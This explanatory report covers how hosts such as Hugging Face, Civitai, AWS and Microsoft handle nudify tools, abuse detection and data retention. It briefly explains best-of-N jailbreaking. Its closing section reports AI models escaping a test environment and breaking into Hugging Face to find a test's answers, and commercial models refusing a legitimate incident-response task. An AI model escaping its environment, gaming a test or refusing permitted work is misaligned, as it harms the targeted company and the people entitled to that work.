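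Hugging Face isn't unusual in this respect. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's app stores, Indicator reported in *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. They were able to make non-consensual nude images with 109 of them (70%), and another 16 refused only some attempts. Apple and Google both review apps before listing them, so reviewing an app in advance doesn't replace checking what it produces.

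### A week of requests

Bouchaud and Semenzin also wanted to know how people use image editors on Hugging Face. No public record of users' requests existed, so the researchers set up their own Spaces, which looked like ordinary image editors with no sexual branding. They told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to. Each visitor got an error message, and the researchers kept the request but no account name, internet address or other identifying data.

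In a week, the researchers collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. They used Gemma 4, an open-weights Google model that can read text and pictures, to sort the submissions into categories, and they checked some of the results by hand. The numbers below come from applying the published percentages to the total, so they are approximate.

| Type of request | Published share | Number |
|---|---|---|
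| All requests | 100% | 1,081 |
| Not sexual, such as removing a background | 27% | 292 |
| Sexual | 73% | 789 |
| Sexual, and meant to undress or otherwise sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual, and aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women were the targets in 95% of the attempts to sexualise somebody, or about 622 requests. A follow-up note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), puts requests involving children at up to 4.5% of the total, which would be about 49 instead of 53. The note doesn't explain this small difference.

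Nearly all of these requests concerned people the researchers couldn't recognise, so a list of famous names would have stopped very few of them. A list of banned English words would also have missed many, because the requests were written in many languages.

The study doesn't report how often Gemma's labels agreed with the researchers' own, but even if one in ten of the "sexual" labels were wrong, about 66% of requests would still be sexual. The number of requests that would have produced NCII is less certain, because some of the people in the pictures may have been AI-generated and others may have consented.

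The number of people who took part is also unknown. The researchers deliberately collected nothing that would identify a visitor, so the 789 sexual requests might have come from hundreds of people or from a few dozen persistent ones. The error message may also have raised the total, because a request reworded after an error would count twice. Removing duplicates only removes identical submissions.

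All the requests came over one week, through Spaces the researchers had set up. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual use. It is plausibly a lower bound for Spaces that do advertise it, but not necessarily for image editors in general. People with ordinary edits to make might prefer a well-known tool, while people refused by other tools might try every new Space they find. A host could settle the question by sampling requests on its established Spaces.

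### What a filter would have stopped

Suppose Hugging Face had placed a filter in front of these Spaces, and assume it caught 90% of attempts to sexualise the person pictured and wrongly blocked 2% of non-sexual requests.

- It stops 90% of 655 requests, or about 590.
- It misses about 65.
- It wrongly blocks 2% of 292 requests, or about 6.

Leaving aside other sexual requests, 99% of these blocks would be correct. The share would be much lower on a service where abuse is rare, as it is when a site checks all its uploads. This is a good reason to filter image editors more strictly than translation tools.

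The calculation leaves out 134 sexual requests that didn't seek to sexualise the person pictured. Hugging Face's policy may have allowed some of these, and a filter that looked only for nudity would block them anyway.

Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest a more precise output check. The host compares the face in the uploaded photograph with the face in the finished picture, separately checks the picture for sexual content, and blocks it if the faces match and the picture is sexual. Free software already exists for both checks.

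They acknowledge that this check has gaps. Somebody has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and a nudity detector may miss a sexualised picture of a clothed person. The check also fails when a user names a celebrity without uploading a photograph, though a host could add a tool that recognises celebrities. Matching faces don't show whether the person agreed, so the check would also block people who edit sexual pictures of themselves.

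Users can reword a request that a filter blocks and try again. If each new wording has an independent 10% chance of getting through, a user has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 65% chance in ten. Suspending users after three blocked requests would cut the chance to 27%, as long as they couldn't return under another name. Anonymous visitors could easily return, so the account check is more important than it first appears.

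Neither real attempts nor the filter's mistakes are independent in this way. A photographer who edits swimwear pictures might set off the filter every day, so automatic suspension would fall hardest on a few legitimate users. Reviewing accounts before suspending them would protect these users.

### Could Hugging Face filter every Space?

Hugging Face has reportedly said that it isn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. In a letter for the Joint Economic Committee, Hassan cites a WIRED article for this claim and asks whether the company has tried either measure. According to the letter, Hugging Face also acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools use and said it was working on the problem.

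Hugging Face's machines carry a Space's traffic, but the company has no general way to tell which part is an instruction and which is a picture, because a Space's author can upload almost any program. One program may send the user's instruction as plain text in a labelled field, while another may scramble it in the browser first or pass it to a different company's server.

Bouchaud, the study's lead researcher, answered this argument in the note with Faddoul. They found that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face used Gradio, a free toolkit for building AI demos. Gradio gives almost any app a standard interface that other programs can use. A tester can therefore automatically send the same picture and instruction to many Spaces and check the results, which is how the AI Forensics prototype works. Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that some Spaces can't be tested this way.

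Their reply only partly meets the objection, because Hugging Face was talking about filtering users' requests and the prototype tests apps. Once a test shows that a Space undresses people in pictures, the host can demand a filter or switch the Space off. But testing can't stop requests to a Space that nobody has tested yet. An author could also write code that refuses the test picture and accepts everything else, or change the app after it passes. The 55 popular Spaces may also differ from the million or so others.

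Gradio could also make live filtering easier. A Gradio app normally declares which of its fields hold text and which hold images. Hugging Face, which has owned Gradio since 2021, could build a check into the toolkit and turn it on by default for image editors. App authors could remove the check or use a different toolkit, but those who had never thought about filters would have one.

Amazon does something similar for customers of Nova Forge, which lets businesses build customised versions of Amazon's Nova models. They can then run these on SageMaker, an AWS service for hosting models. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, AWS may run automated classifiers on these customers' requests and results without storing them. This is much easier than filtering arbitrary programs because Amazon knows how Nova models receive requests,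 but it shows that a host can monitor a model that a customer has changed.

Hugging Face's statement is probably correct if it means that no single filter could cover every Space. It is a much less convincing reason to leave popular image editors unfiltered, since most of those Bouchaud and Faddoul examined use the same toolkit. The argument also doesn't apply to requests that Hugging Face forwards through Inference Providers, because they arrive in a known format.

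Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing. If a test takes one minute on one graphics processor, testing 10,000 Spaces takes about 167 hours. That would cost about $490 at about $2.94 an hour, an eighth of what Hugging Face charges customers for its group of eight processors. The company could afford to repeat the tests every week. Staff time for dealing with the results would cost more, especially if authors disputed them.

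Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action* reports that Hugging Face also updated its terms to limit misuse of the models it hosts, after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns about harm to young people. New terms make it easier to justify removing a Space, but they don't block any requests.

### What cloud services do

Cloud companies have an easier job because they select the models in their catalogues, receive requests in a standard format and know which business is paying. Amazon and Microsoft both monitor for abuse, but they divide the work with customers differently.

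Microsoft filters the models it sells directly through Foundry, its AI service, including OpenAI's. By default, it checks prompts and answers in real time and blocks those that score above a set threshold. Customers can adjust the filters to some extent, but most can't turn the default one off completely without applying for what Microsoft calls "modified content filtering".

Amazon leaves more to the customer. Amazon says Bedrock automatically rejects and reports known child sexual abuse material. Customers decide whether to filter other sexual content, which they can do with Guardrails, a set of filters that AWS also offers for models running outside Bedrock. This lets customers fit the filters closely to their own users, but a careless customer may add none and rely on the model's refusals.

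Both companies also look for patterns of abuse over time. On Foundry, software picks out suspicious activity and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. Another AI model normally reviews the sample without storing it. Microsoft's staff can read stored text only if the system has flagged it or it belongs to a suspicious pattern, and a manager has to approve their access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too.

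In April 2026, AWS told Bedrock customers that its abuse detection was fully automated and that it did not store their requests or have people review them. By November, the European cloud version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described different rules for some models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days if a classifier flags them. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all requests and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the flagged ones.

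AWS doesn't keep flagged traffic in this way for four of OpenAI's open-weights models. AWS gives no reason, but monitoring these models on Bedrock would achieve less, because anyone can download them and run them elsewhere. The rules are strictest for models that people can use only through a host.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry (models sold directly) |
|---|---|---|
| Default filter | Child sexual abuse material in images; customers add other filters | Several types of harmful content in prompts and answers |
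| Records kept for abuse detection | Depends on the model: none, flagged traffic or all traffic | Flagged text that may need human review |
| Human review | Possible for flagged Claude Fable traffic and suspected child abuse images | Possible for flagged text |
| Exemptions | Some customers can have their records deleted at once | Approved customers can avoid storage and human review |
| Enforcement | Email to the customer, then possible suspension | Notice to the customer, then slower service or suspension |

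Exemptions matter because exempt customers may handle medical records or legal papers that they can't let a cloud company's staff read. They also weaken monitoring, since a patient attacker would want an exempt account. Microsoft limits this risk by continuing automated review for exempt customers. If it finds severe or repeated abuse, it may restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again. On Bedrock, eligible customers under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can use the Fable models with no records kept, but only until December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days too, and it plans to let these customers store the data themselves and control the encryption keys.

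A host enforces its rules against the account holder, who may not be the abuser. If one member of the public misuses a company's chatbot, the cloud host sees only the company's account and usually can't suspend just that person. AWS makes customers responsible for what their end users do. It emails them about suspected violations and may cut off their access if they don't answer, so a company that misses the email could have its whole product go offline.

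Microsoft also tests models that customers have trained further. It checks each one for harmful responses and records only whether the customer may deploy it. AWS has run similar automated tests, and its April terms warned that customers might still have to pay for a training job that failed the tests. Like most uploads to Hugging Face, these are modified models made by people outside the host company, but cloud companies test them before running them.

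### Stolen access

An account check fails if the abuser is using somebody else's account. Programs log in to cloud services with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password, and developers sometimes publish these keys by accident. Graeber explains in *Artificial authentication* that a thief with the right key can use the models a company has already set up on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and can create or delete others. If the company has permission to use weaker filters, the thief may get those too.

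In July 2024, Microsoft discovered a group that had collected customers' API keys and was using them to generate images through Azure. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had built software for this and resold the access with instructions for making harmful pictures, including sexual images of celebrities. That December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

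Each request had appeared to come from a paying customer, so suspending the account would have punished the victim. Microsoft could trace the group because it ran the models and had records of how people used them. It cancelled the stolen keys and added safeguards, which it could not have done for a model running on the group's own computers.

### The filter that OctoML imposed on Civitai

A company that runs models for another host can also impose a filter on that host. In 2023 Civitai's image generator depended on OctoML, which produced images from users' prompts on servers rented from Amazon. That December, 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* described the measures the two companies introduced after the outlet reported that OctoML executives thought some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography".

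Civitai acted first, blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms, but in 404 Media's tests the block worked for only some celebrities. It also began automatically applying an add-on, meant to steer the model away from drawing children, to any prompt with a mature theme. Civitai released the add-on on December 5 and had applied it to more than 1.4 million images by that evening. Some users were suspicious when the file appeared in their image settings without explanation.

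OctoML then put its own filter on every picture it made for Civitai. A Civitai manager called the filter "very conservative" and predicted that it would block safe images. Civitai told users on its error page where to complain to OctoML, so OctoML, which ran the model, had to deal with objections from people who weren't its customers.

Soon afterwards OctoML ended the contract, citing its commitment to safe and responsible use of AI. Civitai was already looking for another company to run its models. By Saturday morning it had told users that it had found a likely replacement and that sexual images could be back the next day.

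## Does removing a model reduce harm?

OctoML could stop generating images for Civitai because all the images were made on servers it ran. A host that takes down a stored model has less control, because people who have already downloaded the file can keep using it, share it privately or upload it elsewhere.

Removal can still make the model harder to get and use. People browsing the site no longer find it, and old links stop working. If the host also ran the model, visitors can no longer use it there for free. The maker can't publish improved versions at an address users know. Old copies of an add-on also become less useful as people switch to newer base models, because an add-on usually works only with the base model it was made for.

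Some of what a host provides can't be downloaded. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes Civitai's bounties, which let users offer payment for a particular kind of AI-generated content. Without bounties, someone who kept a copy of a model would still need another way to find a person willing to make a new model.

In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues argue that obstacles like removing a model matter even when copies survive, partly because many of the people who make non-consensual intimate imagery are teenagers. A teenager acting on impulse may not search for another copy the way a determined abuser would.

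### Civitai's ban and the re-uploads

Civitai had always banned non-consensual sexual pictures, but until 2025 it allowed models of real people. Users downloaded these models, combined them with models that depicted sex acts, and made the banned pictures on their own computers or rented ones. Civitai's rules did little to stop this practice, which Maiberg had reported on for 404 Media since 2023 (*Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 2025).

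Payment companies got a much faster response. In early May 2025, under pressure from its payment processor, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes didn't satisfy the processor, and on May 20 Civitai said the processor had cut it off. From May 23, users could no longer buy Buzz, the site's currency for generating images, or start new memberships, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

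On May 22, 2025, Civitai banned all models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners". It also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) that President Trump had signed that week. The ban covered innocent pictures too, including fan art of Indiana Jones if he looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai hoped to bring some of these models back once it could verify consent.

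The ban had some immediate effect. Maiberg quotes one prolific maker of NCII, who wrote on Telegram, "The removal of those models really affect me." Users had already started a project on the chat service Discord to back up Civitai's models, but Civitai made many of them inaccessible sooner than expected. One member said thousands couldn't be saved.

By July the project had hundreds of members and a program for moving models to Hugging Face in batches. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had a list of at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted. A reporter checked the list against the archivists' website and found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. About one in ten had a known copy there within two months. The share with a surviving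 copy anywhere was probably higher, because people could also keep models on their own machines or share them through private channels, as *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out.

The uploaders gave the files names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. Users went to the archivists' website, where they could search by a model's old name, old Civitai link or hash. The website showed sample pictures and linked to the copies on Hugging Face.

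With the researchers' list, Hugging Face could also have used the hashes to look for every exact copy, since renaming a file doesn't change its hash. As far as the public record shows, it acted only on individual reports. The models it left up after Transformer sent it links included a video model of an actress, and the model's page referred to a film released when she was 15. Transformer then found many more deepfake models from the same uploaders. Hugging Face's rules forbade sexual content made without consent but didn't explicitly ban models of real people, so it may have been unsure what to do with an unlabelled file that only reproduced somebody's face.

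Similar models were still available in 2026. In June, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported tools on the site explicitly meant to make fake nudes of named American politicians and a senior judge. In July, *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) reported a search of 160 websites for the names of 5,872 members of parliament in the European Union, which found a downloadable model of one of them on Hugging Face. Neither investigation shows how many of the 5,000 re-uploaded models remained.

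### What happened when a deepfake site closed

Hawkins and colleagues report nearly 15 million downloads before Civitai's ban, but nobody appears to have published a matching figure from afterwards, or counts of abuse before and after. The best evidence on displacement comes from the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large website for sharing deepfake pornography. It shut down on May 5, 2025, after a service provider dropped it. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier.

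*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three other sites, 4chan and two it does not name, between November 2024 and September 2025. It used synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened without an event. For each site, the study matched the section where people shared or requested AI-generated sexual images with a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections that had followed a similar path before the vote. It then compared the section's activity after the vote with the mix's.

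On Website A, the deepfake section gained 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than the mix predicted. The weekly gap was 103 posts and 11 contributors for Website B's section for AI-generated images, and 3,294 posts for 4chan's request board. To test whether these gaps were due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each unaffected section as if it had been the affected one, and none diverged as sharply. 4chan had only ten sections to compare, so its result had a one in ten chance of arising by luck. Two other sections on Website B, for fakes and celebrities, showed no significant change.

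The closure can't explain all of this growth. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts containing media after about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, although it may have been busier towards the end. Website A alone gained several times that number. Its growth also began in mid-March, before either event and around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. AI image tools were improving too, which would have helped the deepfake sections more than the ordinary ones used for comparison. The study gives good evidence that activity on these sites didn't fall, but weaker evidence that the closure made it rise.

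Civitai's ban also fell within the study period, and activity stayed above the predicted level for months afterwards. But the study wasn't designed to test the ban, and many people on these sites may never have needed Civitai's models. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board and found that 86% asked for AI-generated sexual images of someone. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as wives, co-workers and classmates, so removing a model of a film star would have done little to protect them.

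Earlier closures had mixed results. MrDeepfakes launched a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. After two large American sex-advertising sites closed in 2018, advertising and visits grew on foreign sites within months. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite studies in which bans reduced activity and abusive language on the site that imposed them.

Closing a site can help particular victims even if abuse continues elsewhere. Shortly before Shultz published, prosecutors in Manhattan seized eight domains, which ended the exposure of 19 members of parliament, about 13% of the 147 affected politicians Shultz had found. But a site's records can remain in search results after it is seized. More than a month after an earlier seizure of a different site, Shultz could still find 47 of that site's records through Google.

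### A simple measure of displacement

A host can estimate how much use survives a removal by multiplying two numbers:

share of use remaining = share of models that reappear × their reach relative to before

Removing models could prevent most of their use even if most of them reappear. As a hypothetical example, if 80% of the removed models reappear and those models average 20% of their previous use, 16% of the original use remains.

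About 10% of Civitai's models were known to be on Hugging Face. If those copies also had 20% of the originals' reach, only 2% of the use would remain. But archivists probably saved popular models first. If the saved models had accounted for half of all use, 10% of it would remain.

The measure also leaves out people who keep their own copies and people who switch to other tools. The table adds both to the first example, again with assumed values.

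| Assumption | Use remaining |
|---|---|
| 80% of models reappear with 20% of their old reach | 16% |
| In addition, 30% of all use came from people who keep their own copies and carry on as before | 30% + (70% × 16%) = 41% |
| In addition, a quarter of the use that would have stopped moves to other tools | 41% + (25% × 59%) = 56% |

The last assumption is realistic because many tools don't need a model of a particular person. A general image editor can digitally undress anyone in an uploaded photo, and few of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded involved a recognisable public figure. Services that never release their weights can also be misused. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that xAI's Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the peak of its misuse, which began in late December 2025.

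Another omission is where the remaining use takes place. Civitai accepted reports and kept hashes of confirmed child-abuse models so that it could block them. A site that people set up to escape Civitai's rules is unlikely to do either. Even if total use falls, a victim could be worse off if the only remaining copy is on a host that doesn't respond to reports.

### Gating, lower ranking and loss of payment

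A host can gate a model instead of removing it, but gating works badly if the uploader controls access. Hugging Face lets a model's author decide whom to approve, and the author of an abusive model has little reason to refuse anyone. For example, one altered GLM-5.3 that Stokel-Walker found on the site was gated, but users only had to accept its conditions. Gating makes more sense when the host or a trusted developer controls access and the model has real research uses. Unlike removal, it also leaves a record of who downloaded the file.

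Ranking a model lower in search results mainly affects people who aren't looking hard for it. The best evidence comes from digital piracy, where one study cited by Kamachee and colleagues found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is imperfect because a film fan can buy the film instead, but there is no lawful substitute for fake nudes of a classmate. Lower ranking would have done little about the Civitai re-uploads because users found them through another website, whereas deleting the files would at least have broken that website's links.

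Losing payment processing puts pressure on the host itself. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that after processors pressed Civitai, a similar site called Tensor.Art also "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities. Sites that depend on card payments from the public are particularly vulnerable to this pressure. Hugging Face earns money from many other customers and stores public models for free, so the people who moved Civitai's collection there didn't need a payment company's cooperation.

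Sites can also replace payment companies. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after it lost card payments, and that other sites switched to less scrupulous advertisers. A payment company's interests also differ from a victim's. Civitai's processor never had to explain publicly why Civitai's partial restrictions weren't enough, and the ban that followed removed harmless fan art along with the abusive models.

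A host could reasonably combine these measures. It could delete a model built to make nude pictures of a named person and block exact copies, but restrict access to a model with both research and harmful uses. It could rank doubtful models lower while someone investigates them.

### Wrongful removal and what creators think

No host appears to publish how often it removes models by mistake, so the evidence is mostly individual cases. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company removed several models that made the Chinese president sing. A Hugging Face co-founder removed one of them, saying that it broke another software tool's ban on political uses and Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation. Very similar models of President Biden stayed up, which makes the enforcement look arbitrary. Hugging Face was blocked in China at the time and had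 called the block regrettable, but this doesn't prove that it was trying to please the Chinese government.

Civitai's ban avoided that kind of inconsistency by covering everybody, but it also removed lawful satire. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to satirize. Rights of appeal help with individual mistakes, but not when a broad rule plainly forbids a creator's work.

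In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) asked 19 creators about such rules. The creators were adults in the United States who made image models independently and had shared them online, mostly as a hobby. The researchers recruited them through model marketplaces, social media and personal referrals. Each interview lasted 75 to 90 minutes and included a discussion of guidelines based on Civitai's. The researchers then coded the transcripts and looked for common themes.

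All 19 participants recognised that models for making child abuse images or realistic pictures of identifiable people could cause further harm once released. Twelve wanted platforms to act decisively against seriously harmful models. Some thought strict rules would attract more users. The other seven had doubts about strict policies, largely because they couldn't be sure their own models were safe. They built on other people's models and couldn't control what users did afterwards. One participant had found people using his model to make pornography, which he had never intended.

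Several participants wanted clearer rules. A man who made memes of football players worried that a ban on depicting real people would also block harmless jokes. Another participant warned that creators take new restrictions personally, and Kang and colleagues infer that some may leave for other platforms if the changes are abrupt. One creator said that "ethics are boring" and attributed the demand for offensive models to audiences.

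Six participants shared some of their work only in private groups of people they trusted. Platform rules were not the only reason, because they also wanted to stop others from copying their ideas. These groups had weaker safeguards against harm to outsiders. Members might expel someone for stealing a model, but they didn't strictly enforce rules against explicit harm unless it affected another member. If a host's rules drive ordinary creators into such groups, the host can no longer see their models and loses some of its influence over them.

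The sample was small, with 19 participants, 15 of them men. In pilot interviews, people seemed to give answers that made them look responsible, so the researchers changed their questions to reduce this. They didn't set out to recruit creators whose models a host had removed. The study therefore helps explain why well-meaning creators find rules difficult, but it can't show how many creators a ban drives away or how abusers respond.

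### What data would settle the matter

Hosts already hold much of the missing evidence. They could publish weekly download counts for models of real people before a ban, and for any copies that later appeared on their sites. They would also need a comparison group, because abuse was rising quickly anyway and could keep rising after a successful removal, only more slowly than without it. Reports involving generative AI to the main American hotline for child sexual exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to figures cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

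Wagner and Cetinic's list covers at least 50,000 models that Civitai deleted. Other hosts could use hashes to check their collections against it and publish the number of matches. This would give a minimum count of the models that had moved, since changing even a tiny part of a file changes its hash.

Victim reports would help show whether fewer downloads meant less abuse. Researchers would need reports from several hosts and from the sites where people post the pictures, because a fall at one host might only mean that abusers had moved to another. The reports can also mislead, because victims rarely know which model somebody used, and a host that makes complaining easier will receive more complaints.

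In the July 2026 letter for the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked Hugging Face how many tools it had identified as capable of making NCII and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. The answers would show how much of the known problem the company had dealt with, but they would show little about harm unless somebody also measured what users did after the removals. Leaving abusive models up as an experiment would be wrong, but hosts already remove them at different times, so researchers could compare what happened after each removal if the hosts shared their records.

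## What hosts need to see, and who may inspect them

Hosts hold records that outsiders would like to study, but they also lack information they need. Before offering a model, a host needs to know how the developer tested it and where it fails. Afterwards, it needs to hear about safety updates and incidents elsewhere. A host that serves the model must also decide how much of its users' traffic to keep and who may read it.

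### What developers tell hosts

Most of the information a public repository has about a model comes from its model card, the page of documentation that the uploader writes. Hugging Face offers a template with sections for test results and risks. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, looked at how many uploaders provide this information. From the 700,072 repositories on the site in June 2024, they excluded gated repositories and unfinished projects, leaving 456,545 models ready for use. About 15.9% of these (roughly 72,600) had documentation of the developer's tests, and 2.2% (about 10,000) had documentation of risks.

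They then analysed 7,903 models with fuller information (7,902 in the version published in 2025, *Responsible AI in the OSS*). Developers who reported test results were much more likely to document risks, even after the researchers accounted for other features of each project. But among 789 models that had competed on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open language models, the higher a model scored, the less likely its developer was to describe its risks. Hugging Face ran the leaderboard, so it could have required entrants to complete a risk section.

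The 2.2% figure gives a hobbyist's tuned copy the same weight as a major company's release, and some uploaders may reasonably have relied on the base model's card. It also measures only whether documentation existed, not its quality. Chakraborti and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study in which people found the risk section the longest and hardest part of the card. If a host required everyone to complete it, many uploaders would probably paste in a standard paragraph. A few specific questions, such as which version the developer tested and which tests it failed, would be harder to answer with boilerplate.

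Some information shouldn't be on a public page. If a developer discovers a reliable way around its model's refusals, publishing it before a fix is ready helps attackers. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the US government blocked distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after reports of such a weakness in Fable. A cloud company selling a model like Fable needs a private channel for such warnings, so that it can tighten its own filters while the developer works on the model.

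Safety updates are harder for repositories because a developer who publishes a corrected version may not know who has copied or compressed the old one. The host can often find those copies through the base model listed on their pages. If developers told the host which files a correction replaced, the host could warn the people who adapted the old version and put a notice on each old page.

### Who may read a request

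On cloud services, which company processes a customer's data can depend on which of two similar products the customer buys. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data when a business uses Claude directly, through Microsoft Foundry or through Claude Platform on AWS, but Amazon processes it when the business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud offers both arrangements, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google.

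Until June 2026, many businesses could use any Claude model under a zero-retention contract, under which the provider doesn't store requests or answers after replying. Anthropic then made an exception for its most capable models, the Mythos and Fable families. From June 9, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires that requests and answers be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. On Bedrock and Google's own service, customers must turn on storage before they can use the models, and the stored data stays with the cloud company.

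| Arrangement | What the provider stores | For how long | Who may read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Claude models, zero retention | No text, unless software flags it or the law requires storage | Up to two years if flagged | Reviewers, if flagged |
| Mythos and Fable, from Anthropic | All requests and answers | 30 days, longer if flagged | A few approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag |
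| Fable 5 and 5.1, on Bedrock | All requests and answers | Up to 30 days | Amazon staff, if flagged |
| Mythos and Fable, with customer-held storage | No text; the customer stores it | The customer decides | The customer |

Even "zero retention" contracts have exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its automated safety checks under these contracts, but not the text it checked.

Anthropic states that, by default, none of its staff can read stored conversations. An approved reviewer can do so only through a controlled route, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewer can't alter. Customers have to trust Anthropic on most of this, although some can get access records and control the encryption keys.

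### Zero retention and abuse detection

A bank or hospital has good reasons to want a zero-retention contract. Its requests may contain account details or medical notes, and if the host doesn't keep them, nobody can steal or subpoena them from the host. Under such a contract, software can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare today's request with last week's.

Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If each variation has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. A check that examines each request separately would not detect the repeated attempts.

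Keeping only automated flags solves part of this problem. If one account sets off 300 flags in an hour, the host can see that something is wrong without storing any of the text. But if the account belongs to a security company testing its own software, nobody can clear it by reading the requests. Flags are also useless against an attacker who splits the work into requests that each look harmless.

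Short retention lets software look for patterns across those requests, but it is less useful against slow campaigns. OpenAI's investigation of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, for instance, traced the incident back to May 8, more than two months earlier. If OpenAI had kept its own test records for only 30 days, it would have struggled to reconstruct how the incident began. Longer retention would help investigators, but it would also expose more of everyone else's data to theft.

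Review on suspicion limits how much text people read. It works best combined with one of the other methods, because the reviewer needs a flag to know where to look and some stored text to read.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since tried to keep monitoring while giving up access to the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI began testing with customers in August. The system looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the requests' text. That text can stay on the customer's own machines, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys the customer controls.

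Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer-held arrangement in the table. Customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack reports, but they keep it in their own cloud accounts. When these systems flag something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

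This arrangement suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the bank wants to catch the abuser and knows its own staff. It is a poor safeguard against a customer that is itself the abuser, because that customer receives the alert. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on how carefully the provider chooses who may use it. For everyone else, storing data for 30 days with limits on who may read it seems reasonable for models that can help break into computer systems, but would be much harder to justify for a translation tool.

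### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion partly through a language model that sorts its security alerts. Staff then needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards, in the company's words, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

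Staff instead ran the open-weights model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, and Hugging Face estimates that it would usually take days. Because the model ran in-house, neither the attack data nor the credentials it contained left the company.

Hugging Face did not yet know who was behind the attack. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their refusals for the test. The models got out of their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

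Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. It identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

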